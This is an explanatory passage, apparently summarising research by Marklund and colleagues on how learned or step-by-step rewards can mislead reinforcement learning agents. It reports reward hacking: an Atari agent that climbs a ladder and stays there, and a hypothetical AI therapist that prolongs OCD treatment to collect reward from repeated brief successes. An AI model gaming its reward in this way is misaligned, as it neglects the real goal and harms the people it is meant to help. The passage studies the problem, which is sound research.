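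Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward function, learned from therapists' transcripts, gives a reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A patient who recovers stops coming, so the AI can get more reward by producing repeated brief successes than by curing anybody.

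The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real reward functions will fit their exact definition of the mistake. They expect problems when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a promising but unrewarding position is easy to stay in. A supervisor could reduce the risk by rewarding only ends, but the agent would then get less guidance and might learn much more slowly.

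In the proofs, the supervisor is always right about which states lead to the goal. A supervisor less capable than the agent will have some false beliefs about how to reach the goal, and rewarding the agent for acting on them would teach it to avoid better methods. Someone grading AlphaGo's moves one by one would probably have marked down move 37, which surprised experts. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its reward depended only on who won, which even a weak player can judge.
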